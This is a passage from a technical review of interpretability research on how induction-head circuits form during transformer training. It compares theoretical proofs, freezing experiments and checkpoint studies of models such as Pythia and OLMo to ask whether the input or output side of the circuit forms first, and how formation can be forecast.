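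Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a component can also begin to form from a different circuit. They again used the image-label task with 12,800 characters. When each character kept the same label throughout training, a model could find the matching image in the context, as an induction circuit does, or learn each character's label and look for that label in the context. Models learned the first strategy quickly and later replaced it with the second.

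When the researchers randomized the labels so that only the induction strategy could work, models struggled to learn anything. But when they supplied the second layer and unembedding from a finished model that had switched to the other strategy, the induction strategy formed quickly. The two strategies share a second layer that attends to a label and copies it, so the first layer only had to learn its own part. The output side clearly sped up the input side here, but without the reverse experiment, we can't tell which side has the larger effect.

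The donor's stage of training also mattered. In a stricter version of the experiment, the supplied layers came from a model that had never been able to use the induction strategy. They helped only if they were taken when that model had trained on between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Layers taken sooner had presumably not learned enough, and the researchers suggest that layers taken later had specialized too much.

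Freezing is also more complicated in networks where several components could do the same job. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. They trained small models to repeat five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. Normally, the recurrent layers took over this retrieval task. When the researchers froze those layers partway through training, the attention layers began to learn the task almost at once, and their gradients gradually grew to about ten times the normal size.

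If the freeze started before about step 125, the attention layers kept performing the function after unfreezing and got even better at it. If it started later, the recurrent layers resumed performing the function. A temporary freeze can therefore permanently change which component performs a function, as well as when it forms. Shen and colleagues used this to improve language models of up to a billion parameters by freezing their recurrent layers early in training.

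In a language model with many heads and layers, freezing a previous-token head might only cause another head to take its place. If the circuit then formed on time, that wouldn't show that a previous-token head was unnecessary. This matters less in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, where each matrix has one function and no other matrix can easily replace it.

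## When the input side forms first

In several proofs, training the first layer before the second produces an induction circuit, which seems to contradict output-first order. The implications of these proofs depend on what the later part of the network contains when training starts, and in two of the proofs it already contains much of the solution. Tasks whose training data give each early layer a direct learning signal provide better evidence for input-first order.

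### Two proofs that train layers in a chosen order

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied a broader version of Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain task. In their version, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, let each token depend on several earlier ones. Both proofs assume that one set of weights is trained at a time.

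| | Nichani and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learns first | First-layer attention | Feed-forward layer, which selects the earlier tokens to compare |
| Learns second | Second-layer matching matrix | First-layer attention |
| Learns third | – | One number $a$, the strength of the second layer's matching |
| Already present at the start | Correct output matrix; a small multiple of the correct matching matrix | Correct copying and matching operations; a small positive $a$; first-layer heads that each lean towards a different earlier token |

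In the model of Nichani and colleagues, the matching matrix starts at $\beta_0 I$, where $\beta_0$ is small and $I$ is the identity matrix. An induction head has to match each token with itself, so this matrix already points in the right direction and lacks only strength. The first layer's attention scores $A_{ij}$, for position $i$ looking back at position $j$, start at zero. For long sequences, their first gradient is approximately

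$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{S\,T}\cdot\frac{1}{i}\,(g_{ij} - \bar g_i),$$

where $S$ is the number of different tokens, $T$ is the sequence length, $g_{ij}$ measures how much the token at $j$ reveals about the token at $i$, and $\bar g_i$ is its average over $j$. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain, so the parent has the largest $g_{ij}$. The first step therefore already favours the right position.

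The factor $\beta_0$ means that the first layer would learn nothing if the matching matrix started at zero. Its starting direction matters too. The proof assumes that all tokens are statistically alike, so a small matching matrix can affect this gradient only through how far its diagonal entries exceed its average entry. For a random matrix, that difference is as likely to be negative as positive, and a negative difference would push the first layer away from the parent. In Edelman and colleagues' model, all entries start equal, so the difference is zero.

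The matching step can start learning while the first layer is still untrained because, as in the item-label task, that layer already leaves a trace of earlier tokens. The trace gives the matching matrix a gradient that doesn't shrink with $\beta_0$. So if both layers learned together from a small enough $\beta_0$, the matching step should start learning first. Nichani and colleagues trained full two-layer transformers and found the expected structure in the final weights, but those weights don't show which part formed first.

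In the proof by Chen and colleagues, the first two stages take times proportional to $1/a(0)$, where $a(0)$ is the starting strength of the matching, so they too would never finish if the later layer started at zero. Chen and colleagues describe the staging as mainly an analytical convenience and report similar convergence when everything trains together. They expect the same stages to arise naturally, because the feed-forward layer converges exponentially fast, the first-layer attention polynomially and $a$ only logarithmically.

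Those rates describe how quickly each component approaches its final value, not when it starts to form. Under the proof's approximations, the initial growth rate of $a$ doesn't depend on the size of $a$, whereas the feed-forward layer's growth rate is proportional to $a$. In joint training, $a$ should therefore leave its tiny starting value well before the feed-forward layer has changed much, so it could be the first component to start growing even if it is the last to reach its final value.

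### Easy examples and visible intermediate steps

The data can make the input side form first if early layers are useful before the later ones have formed. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates $k$ lookups given in the prompt with $k$ lookups that the model has to memorize. In the paper's everyday example, a prompt gives the day of the football game, says that John plays quarterback, and asks which day John plays. The model has to have memorized that quarterback is a football position.

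Each lookup is a permutation of $N$ elements. A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can solve the task by doubling. The first layer combines one memorized lookup with one from the prompt, and each later layer joins two equally long chains from the layer below. If every training example has the full length $k$, then for a broad class of algorithms often used to model gradient descent, either the number of queries or the precision must grow exponentially with $k$. If the data includes shorter chains, the number of examples need only grow polynomially.

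Wang and colleagues prove this in two ways. In the first proof, the model trains on chains of length 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, and one layer learns at each stage, so the schedule imposes the order. In the second, training mixes all these lengths from the start and updates all the attention matrices together. The layers still form one per gradient step, from the input upwards, so the second proof is much stronger evidence for input-first order.

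The input side forms first because an untrained layer passes nothing useful to the layer above. It attends to all positions equally, so it outputs their average. A permutation's list of answers contains every element exactly once, so this average is the same for every permutation. The next layer therefore receives a constant, and its gradient is zero. The item-label proof, by contrast, relied on the weak trace that its untrained first layer left.

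This exact cancellation depends on the model having no causal mask, the rule in language models that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With a mask, untrained attention would average over only part of the list, and that average would depend on the permutation. The later layers would then receive a weak trace of the permutation and might start learning before the input side forms.

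The output side also has a head start here. Each layer has its own output matrix, which starts as a small multiple of a correct one, and the value matrices are fixed. The proof therefore establishes the order in which the attention layers form, but it doesn't show that attention would form before an output map that had to be learned from scratch.

Wang and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer, with learned embeddings and the Adam optimizer. It learned chains of length 4 when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained only on length 4. This supports the claim that easy examples help in ordinary networks, but it doesn't test whether the layers formed in the same order.

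Intermediate answers can play the same role as easy examples. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model to multiply $k$ numbers, each 1 or −1, at unknown positions in a longer list. The calculation forms a tree in which the numbers are multiplied in pairs, then the results are multiplied in pairs, until one number remains. Learning from the final product alone is exponentially hard, but the model can learn efficiently if the training data include the intermediate products, known as a chain of thought.

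At first, the model receives every intermediate product, and the first layer learns to compute the lowest level of products. When that level is hidden, the first layer supplies the missing products internally, and the second layer learns the next level from them. By the end of training, the model receives only the original numbers and computes the answer in one pass. In an experiment with a four-layer model and 30 numbers, 16 of them relevant, the loss jumped each time more products were hidden, then fell back to nearly zero. The final model had perfect validation accuracy, and each layer attended to the pairs it had to multiply.

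Huang and colleagues fixed much of this order in advance. Gates allow each layer to write only at the positions for its own level, and rounding the weights after each step stops later training from changing finished layers. While all the products are visible, a single layer could in principle learn every multiplication in the tree, since each one has two visible inputs, but the gates prevent this. The theorem therefore shows that this schedule can build a circuit from the input upwards, but not that a transformer without assigned levels would distribute the multiplications across its layers in the same way.

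Their analysis also explains why the later layers struggle to start learning on their own. Uniform attention over many random 1s and −1s gives an average near zero, and the fixed feed-forward step turns zero into −1. Nearly every position then holds the same value, so the layer above has almost nothing to learn from.

### Later heads that reuse an induction head

The proofs assign layers to steps, but a transformer can also learn its own arrangement. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024), which predates the item-label proof, studies models trained to follow chains of lookups. If the context contains the pairs C D, B C and A B, a model given A has to find B, then C, then D. A one-step chain is the ordinary induction problem.

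In one version of the task, the model had to output every token in the chain, so each additional step it learned reduced the loss. In every run of this version, the loss for the first step fell below a fixed threshold before the loss for the second, and so on along the chain. In the other version, the model had to output only the last token, and all 64 models trained on it failed, even with chains of only three steps.

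Muşat then tracked attention in a 24-layer model with one head per layer, trained for 800 epochs on chains of four steps. The loss fell slowly for about 450 epochs, until an induction head that retrieved the first token suddenly emerged across layers 14 and 21. Soon after, a head in layer 22 used that circuit to retrieve the second token. Heads in layers 23 and 24 then reused the earlier heads to retrieve the third and fourth. The last head formed much later than the one before it, possibly because it needed larger changes to the existing circuit.

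This is clear evidence that whole stages can start working in order from the input upwards. It is weaker evidence about when each head's weights formed, because Muşat dated a head to the epoch when its average attention to the correct position passed 0.5, and attention scores are biased towards input-first order. The separate losses don't remove this bias, since the model also needs the earlier tokens to answer the later steps.

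The order of formation within the induction circuit is still unresolved. Muşat describes layers 14 and 21 as one circuit that emerges abruptly, so we can't tell from the growth of the later heads which of the two formed first.

One of Muşat's ablations suggests that the later part could at least have started forming before the earlier part was finished. In each finished model, the first useful layer attended to the previous position. Making its attention uniform left the error between 0.05 and 0.1, whereas removing any other useful attention path raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89. Muşat concludes that the first layer enables later information flow without contributing directly to the output. But if that flow mostly survives uniform attention, the later heads may be able to find their targets from an average of the earlier tokens, as in the item-label proof.

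### A function that moves between layers

A component can also help the model in one layer and later perform the same function in another. *Beyond Induction Heads* trained two-layer transformers to infer which of three tasks applied to a sequence. Each task assigned labels to 64 classes of items differently. The model saw four labelled examples from one task and then had to label a new item, whose answer it usually could not copy from the context.

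With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three phases:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item |
| About 75% | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the new item |
| 100% | Joins each example to its label | Attends to the example labels |

In the first phase, the model has memorized the possible labels for each item but cannot identify which task applies. In the second, it uses the labels in the context to narrow down the task, without matching them to their items. The final circuit uses complete item-label pairs.

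The order here depends on whether we compare steps or layers. Attention to the labels, the later step in the final circuit, appears before the step that joins items to labels, which looks like output-first order. However, this attention first appears in the first layer, which changes its behaviour before the second layer does. At the start of the final phase, both layers change at about the same time, so the measurements don't show whether the new first-layer step enabled the new second-layer step or the reverse.

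The paper also calculates how much the model can gain from looking only at labels. In a simplified version with two tasks, four examples, and no repeated items or labels, each new item has two possible answers. If the wrong answer appears as a label in the examples, the model can rule it out. The formula for the best accuracy simplifies to

$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. This gives 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32, and models restricted to this kind of attention matched the predictions closely.

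As $K$ grows, this partial credit disappears, which explains why models in the three-task setting skipped the second phase with 128 or 256 classes. When items within a class varied too much to memorize easily, models skipped both early phases and formed the final circuit directly. Models can therefore form the final circuit without the intermediate ones, which appear when the data make them useful.

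Adding a second head to each layer made the accuracy curve smoother. One head kept attending to the new item, while the other went through a pattern like the one in the second phase and eventually formed the full circuit. The same internal changes can therefore occur even when the accuracy curve is smooth.

### Why settling is different from forming

An older result about image classifiers can look like general evidence for input-first order. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared each layer's activations during training with its final activations. Layers near the input reached their final representations earlier than layers near the output. Freezing the layers one after another, starting from the input, saved computation without reducing accuracy.

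This is evidence about when layers settle. A later layer's activations depend on the layers before it, so they will usually keep changing until those layers stop, even if the later layer learned something useful first. The similarity measure is also unaffected by invertible linear transformations, so an untrained first layer that preserves most of the information in an image can already resemble the trained one quite closely.

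In the equations from the item-label proof, the output map $\gamma$ forms first but settles after the first layer's attention. With 32 pairs, $\gamma$ levels off near 1 long before the other components form. When attention begins to focus on the right label, the best value of $\gamma$ changes, so $\gamma$ rises above 2 and then falls back towards 1 as the remaining errors in attention disappear. When the first layer's attention comes within 10% of its final value, $\gamma$ is still about 40% above its final value.

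Successful freezing has the same limitation. Even if the first layer of an image classifier needs no more training after a certain step, later layers may have been useful well before then, and their error signals may have shaped the first layer. To find out, researchers would need to know when each layer first acquired its function.

### What decides between the two orders

A model with two numbers captures the main difference between these cases. Let $u$ be what an early component has learned and $v$ what a later one has learned, both starting at zero:

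$$L = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - (u+\ell)(v+r)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the useful signal that the early component passes on before any training, and $r$ is how well the later part can already use such a signal. Both are small and not negative. With $E$ for the remaining error, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = E\,(v+r), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = E\,(u+\ell).$$

At the start, the early component grows in proportion to $r$ and the later one in proportion to $\ell$. The difference $(u+\ell)^2-(v+r)^2$ never changes, so the early component grows faster throughout if $r$ is larger than $\ell$, and the later one does if $\ell$ is larger. If both are zero, neither can start growing. A model trained only on the hardest examples is close to this case. Partial credit for the early component could also make it form first, even with nothing useful above it.

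The item-label proof has a small $\ell$ and no $r$, so matching grows before the previous-token step. In the permutation task, $\ell$ is zero for each layer above an untrained one, and every layer has its own loss and a partly correct output matrix. The attention layers therefore form in order from the input upwards. The model of Nichani and colleagues has both $\ell$ and $r$. Its first layer forms first because the training schedule holds the second layer fixed.

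As in the three-number model, the lead is slight when the starting values are small. For example, with $r = 0.1$ and $\ell = 0$, $v$ is already 0.41 when $u$ reaches 0.5.

The condition explains less about in-context meta-learning. Attention to the labels earns partial credit in the first layer, which explains why it appears there early. But the two-number model gives each component a fixed place in the network, so it can't explain why attention to the labels later moves to the second layer, or which layer changes first.

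## What checkpoints of language models show

In ordinary text, a previous-token head may lower the loss even without an induction circuit, because the preceding word helps to predict the next one. Most of the proofs and small experiments used tasks that ruled this out. Researchers have examined language models at successive checkpoints to find the order in ordinary training. By their measures, previous-token heads mostly appear before induction heads or at the same checkpoint. There is much less evidence about when each head's weights were learned.

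### The phase change

This work goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model (one to six layers) over about 10 billion tokens. The larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had about 15 checkpoints each, mostly saved each time the number of training steps doubled.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives each head a prefix-matching score. The score is measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, and it is the head's average attention from each token to the one that followed that token's earlier occurrence. The paper measures in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th.

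Both measures rose abruptly in the same window, called a phase change. It ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. The difference in loss was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and about 0.4 afterwards, regardless of model size. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, showed no such change. From the start of the phase change onwards, removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all in-context learning.

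Models that shared a dataset saw it in the same order, so the 34 models are not independent tests. The learning rate was also still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' window. But another set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same change, so a particular stretch of text is unlikely to have caused it.

The main gap in the evidence on order is that prefix matching shows only when the induction head formed. It doesn't show whether the previous-token heads formed earlier or in the same window.

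### Building the previous token into the keys

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head has an extra trainable number $\alpha$, and the key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of two keys:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In "A B C A", the key at B now includes part of the key for A, so a query for A can match B directly. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ falls towards 0, the head matches only on preceding tokens and no longer needs a previous-token head.

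With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Evidently, one-layer models normally have no way to get information about the preceding token into the keys, and two-layer models take time to learn one.

The circuit forms sooner with smeared keys whichever component normally forms first, so the experiment doesn't show the usual order. If the matching step usually starts forming only after the previous-token head is finished, smeared keys remove that delay. If it usually starts first, using the weak signal from an untrained first layer, smeared keys replace that signal with a much stronger one.

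The size of the speed-up is also hard to interpret, because smeared keys supply more than a previous-token head would. They give every head information about the preceding token in the format that its own key matrix produces, so no later layer has to learn which subspace to read. Heads unrelated to induction could use this information too. Olsson and colleagues tried the change only in models with one or two layers, and they consider the result weak evidence about large models.

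### A small model in which previous-token heads come first

The clearest order comes from a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which they estimated at each checkpoint as

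$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the checkpoint's weights, $\ell_n$ for the loss on $n$ samples and $\beta$ for a scaling constant. The average is over random weights $w$ near $w^*$, drawn more often where the loss is low. A low coefficient means many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Each point where the coefficient levelled off marked the end of a stage.

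The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences. Two previous-token heads formed in the third stage and two induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. *Embryology of a Language Model*, which studies the same model, puts the end of the third stage at about step 8,500 and the end of the fourth at step 17,500. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds.

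However, the date for the induction heads comes from their prefix-matching scores, which depend on the output of the previous-token heads. When Fittschen and colleagues switched off the two previous-token heads in a larger model, the score of a fully trained induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01, although its own weights were unchanged.

One measurement suggests that the scores lagged behind the weights in the small model too. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that K-composition between the two kinds of head rose gradually from about step 2,000. Most of the change in the prefix-matching scores came after step 8,500. The connection between the two layers was therefore growing thousands of steps before the induction heads worked, though this measure can't show which layer was changing.

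The same paper measures this development in another way, with susceptibilities. The susceptibility of a component $C$ to a token $y$ that follows a text $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the overall loss, $\phi_C$ is the rise in that loss when only $C$'s weights are disturbed, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token in question. A negative value suggests that the component helps to predict that token. For tokens that an induction circuit could predict, the average susceptibilities started to change in both layers at around step 2,000 and changed rapidly sometime before step 10,000. This suggests that the layers developed together to some extent, which the order of the attention scores hides.

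### Coarser evidence from larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* finds when both kinds of head form in three models of about a billion parameters, using up to ten checkpoints of each. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. OLMo 1B was trained on about 3 trillion tokens of a different collection of text, and OLMoE on about 5 trillion.

| Model | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Apparent order |
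|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer model | third stage, up to about step 8,500 | fourth stage, up to step 17,500 | previous-token first |
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion tokens | same checkpoint |
| OLMo 1B | 117 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens | induction first |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | both by the first checkpoint |

OLMo 1B looks like an exception only because the milestones are unequal, with 30 heads required for the previous-token milestone and three for the induction milestone. The paper also dates individual circuits by their strongest heads, and by that measure previous-token heads form within the first 2.1% of training in all three models. In OLMo 1B, that is no later than the 52-billion-token checkpoint, which is less than half the token count in the table, and possibly much earlier.

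*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examined three smaller models and found exactly one head in each with extreme attention to the previous token, about 24,000 to 82,000 times the baseline. But the strongest head may not be the one whose formation time matters. In Pythia 160M, that head is in layer 3, while *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* identifies a previous-token head in layer 2 as part of the circuit it studies. A better comparison would use the formation time of the previous-token head whose output each induction head reads.

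Checkpoints also have to start early enough to show the order in which components form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites a range of 64 million to 3 billion tokens for the emergence of induction heads, and treats Pythia as the only public family with early enough checkpoints to study it. The OLMoE result is therefore almost no evidence about order.

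Evidence from ordinary text suggests that previous-token heads start working before induction heads or at about the same time. The two are clearly separated in time only in the small two-layer model. This doesn't contradict the proofs in which the matching weights start to grow first, because an induction head can't attend correctly until it has something to match. None of these measures shows separately when the output map forms, so they can't establish whether it could already copy before either kind of head started working.

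### Whether previous-token heads are useful alone

If previous-token heads do form first, the simplest explanation is that they improve predictions even without an induction head. The next word is easier to predict from "United States of" than from "of" alone. A head that carries forward information about the preceding token could therefore improve predictions immediately, through the output layer.

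Wang and colleagues, in their study of how heads specialise, found some support for this in the small two-layer model. They computed the learning coefficient for one head at a time, and also changed the data used to compute it in order to measure how much a head had learned about a particular kind of text. They used data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple patterns. The results, together with ablations, indicated that the heads that became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict short, common sequences at step 8,500, before the induction circuit worked.

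But the timing is also consistent with an influence from the second layer. According to Wang and colleagues, the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model in the third stage, which is also when its previous-token heads form. If these heads helped at that point only in ways that a one-layer model could match, the two models should have stayed closer together. Partial credit could explain why some heads began to attend to the previous position, and a growing connection to the second layer could explain why they then specialised in it.

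Evidence that a previous-token head helps an induction head to form is mixed too. Fittschen and colleagues started one model from a donor trained on brackets. It inherited one previous-token head but formed induction heads no earlier than an ordinary model. This may be because a head can attend to the previous token without passing on that token's identity in a usable form. The English donor's previous-token heads did give a large head start when copied with its first layer.

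Three experiments would test the explanation more directly. One would remove a previous-token head's direct contribution to the prediction at early checkpoints, while leaving unchanged what later heads receive from it. If this raised the loss at checkpoints before any induction head works, it would show that the previous-token head is already useful alone, but not that it formed because it was useful.

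A stronger test would be to train a two-layer model whose second-layer keys don't receive the first layer's output. The usual induction circuit couldn't form, so any previous-token heads would have another cause. If they still appeared at the usual point in training, the induction circuit couldn't be driving their timing.

Smeared keys allow a similar test in models that can still do induction. In a two-layer model with smeared keys, the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. If previous-token heads still formed at the usual time, they would probably be serving another purpose, such as predicting common three-word sequences. If they didn't form, their value in ordinary models would seem to come mainly from their role in the induction circuit.

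### The heads change after the function forms

A function can survive while the heads that perform it change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tests for this turnover by scoring every head at every checkpoint, instead of following only the heads that matter at the end. For each model, it compares the induction heads at formation (the heads above the threshold at the first checkpoint where any head passes) with those at the end of training. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The paper's figures imply these counts:

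| Model | At formation | Kept | Lost | Added | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the threshold varied from 30 to 100 times the baseline, so borderline heads can't explain all of it. In OLMoE, the two induction heads that were strongest at formation fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times by the end of training.

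OLMo 1B's overlap is low for a different reason, because its one early head kept the role and two others joined it. At least one other head must have gained the role and lost it between the two dates. At least three heads passed the threshold at 23 billion tokens, but one of the final three didn't pass until the last checkpoint.

Losing the attention pattern doesn't always mean leaving the circuit. The paper removed groups of heads and measured the change in accuracy on an artificial induction test, in percentage points:

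| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: heads that later lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that later lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The three Pythia heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. They no longer contributed to induction. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead started attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, and removing one of them alone still caused a 3.1-point drop. A third OLMoE head became a sink, and removing it made almost no difference.

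The finished OLMoE model gets only 4–5% of the test right, so removing either group of heads eliminates most of its accuracy. This suggests that the groups do different jobs in one computation, rather than that the newer heads replaced the older ones. The version of the circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2 includes a head that finds the earlier copy of the current token, which the textbook circuit lacks. If OLMoE uses something similar, its previous-token heads may not be the input-side component whose formation should be dated.

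These are three single runs, so another run could lose and recruit different heads. Where a head forms seems largely accidental. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same initial transformer layers three times, changing only the embeddings, tokenizer and data order, and no head became an induction head in all three runs. When they started from a donor model trained on English, its induction heads kept their role in every run. But those runs lasted only about 141 million tokens, so they don't show whether inherited heads would keep their role over hundreds of billions.

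*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed Pythia 160M over 300 billion tokens of training and independently found turnover among its attention heads. One head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that function as another head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks didn't fall.

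### Tracing a finished circuit backwards

A researcher who finds the three induction heads in the finished Pythia 1B and traces them back through its checkpoints would find only two of the five heads that pass the threshold at 6 billion tokens, when the function appears. One of the missed heads scores 164 times the baseline, close to the leading head's 172. The three final heads do not all pass at the same checkpoint until 80 billion tokens, so requiring the complete final circuit would date the function more than ten times too late.

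When induction first appeared in OLMoE, the heads that later lost the pattern accounted for 10.3 points of accuracy, and the heads that joined later accounted for only 1.7. A history of only the late joiners would leave out most of what made the model capable of induction at that point.

Tracing the final model's heads back through earlier checkpoints can also distort the order in which components appear to form. In the two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, few previous-token heads lost their role, but the set of induction heads changed considerably. Backward tracing would therefore tend to compare original previous-token heads with later induction heads, making previous-token heads look earlier even if the first heads of both kinds had formed together.

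Rescoring every head at each checkpoint avoids much of this problem. Ablations are still necessary because OLMoE's duplicate-finding heads contribute to induction without showing the induction pattern. A researcher would have to search for the circuit at the checkpoint where the ability first appears, then follow it through later checkpoints.

A circuit's organisation may be easier to trace than its heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tested this on unfinished sentences about two people. For example, given "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the fully trained Pythia 160M, induction heads supply information about the repeated name, other heads use that information to steer attention away from the name, and name-mover heads copy the other name.

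The paper measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of these connections by altering one group of heads and letting the change reach the answer only through the next group. It repeated the measurements at later checkpoints of four models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The connections stayed important even when individual heads changed roles, with scores generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The measurements began only after every type of component had appeared, so they support tracing the general method back to that point but can't show how it formed.

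### Name-movers, successor heads and bracket matching

The same study offers some evidence about the order in which components form in other circuits. It examined Pythia models at up to 154 checkpoints each. After the first few, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. The study identified circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and measured performance in models with up to 12 billion.

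| Component | What it does | When it emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | continue a repeated pattern | soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor heads | predict the next item in a sequence | at about the same time |
| Name-mover heads | copy the correct name | 2–8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression heads | lower the score of repeated words | at about the same time as name-movers |

In the name task, induction heads come before name-movers in the computation and seem to emerge slightly earlier or at the same time. This weakly favours input-first order. However, the dates for induction heads come from a different task, and the study doesn't date the heads that connect induction heads to name-movers. It also scored only heads that belonged to the circuit at each checkpoint. When a model is still bad at a task, the method can't identify a meaningful circuit, so it could miss a component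 that formed much earlier.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* suggests that models could learn abilities in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. If so, a component's place in the circuit may not determine when it forms. This would explain why models of different sizes, trained on the same data, acquired components at similar times. Induction heads might then form before name-movers simply because repeated text is more common than sentences that require choosing between two names.

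*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* finds that, in the three models with about a billion parameters, attention sinks first appear in or near the middle layers and reach the layers closest to the input much later or never. In OLMo 1B, the first sink appears in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but none appears in layer 2 until 264 billion. This is evidence against a general rule that specialised heads develop from the bottom of a network upwards. These sinks are not known to feed into one another, so the order in which they appear isn't evidence about the order within a circuit.

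The best-described circuit other than induction predicts multigrams, common sequences of several tokens that sometimes have gaps between them. Wang and colleagues found that heads in both layers of their small model first learned simple multigrams independently. From around the end of the third stage, the first-layer heads gradually lost some of these multigrams and began to support the second-layer heads, which shifted to more complicated ones.

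One second-layer head came to specialise in closing brackets. To test whether it depended on the first layer, the researchers replaced the signal it received from the first-layer multigram heads with an average. For nested brackets, this replacement began to raise the loss at about the point in training when they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. By the end of training, it had little effect on unnested brackets, which the second-layer head could handle without the first-layer signal.

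Both ends of this circuit were therefore useful before they worked together, and the connection between them formed last. Partial credit can cause two components to start forming at the same time. When it does, we learn less about the circuit from when each head forms than from when one head begins to rely on the other.

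## Forecasting when a circuit will form

A forecast of circuit formation can predict which component will form next, when the whole circuit will start working, or whether it will form at all. Researchers can now predict fairly well when the induction circuit will form, in one case before training begins, and they have a rough rule for whether it will form. Nobody appears to have used gradients measured during an ordinary language-model run to predict the order in which components form, although theories of small networks make predictions of that kind.

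### A date from the training set-up

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits its equation to 35 models. The researchers trained 29 of them, with 50 to 350 million parameters, on up to a billion tokens of web text. The other six are Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers fitted three straight segments to the curve of its best prefix-matching score and used the first bend as the date, which marks when the score starts to rise rather than when the circuit is complete.

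If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the predicted number of steps is

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

A step processes $BC$ tokens, so the equivalent number of tokens is $T B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference.

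For the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. That fits the Pythia 1B checkpoints, where the leading induction head was only slightly above its baseline at 1.1 billion tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts include $BC$, which varied by a factor of thousands between models, so they would correlate to some extent even if the formula were poor. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the equation to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of steps for the other seven. It explained 77–93% of the variance. They also repeated six set-ups with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the formation dates was only about 2–16%.

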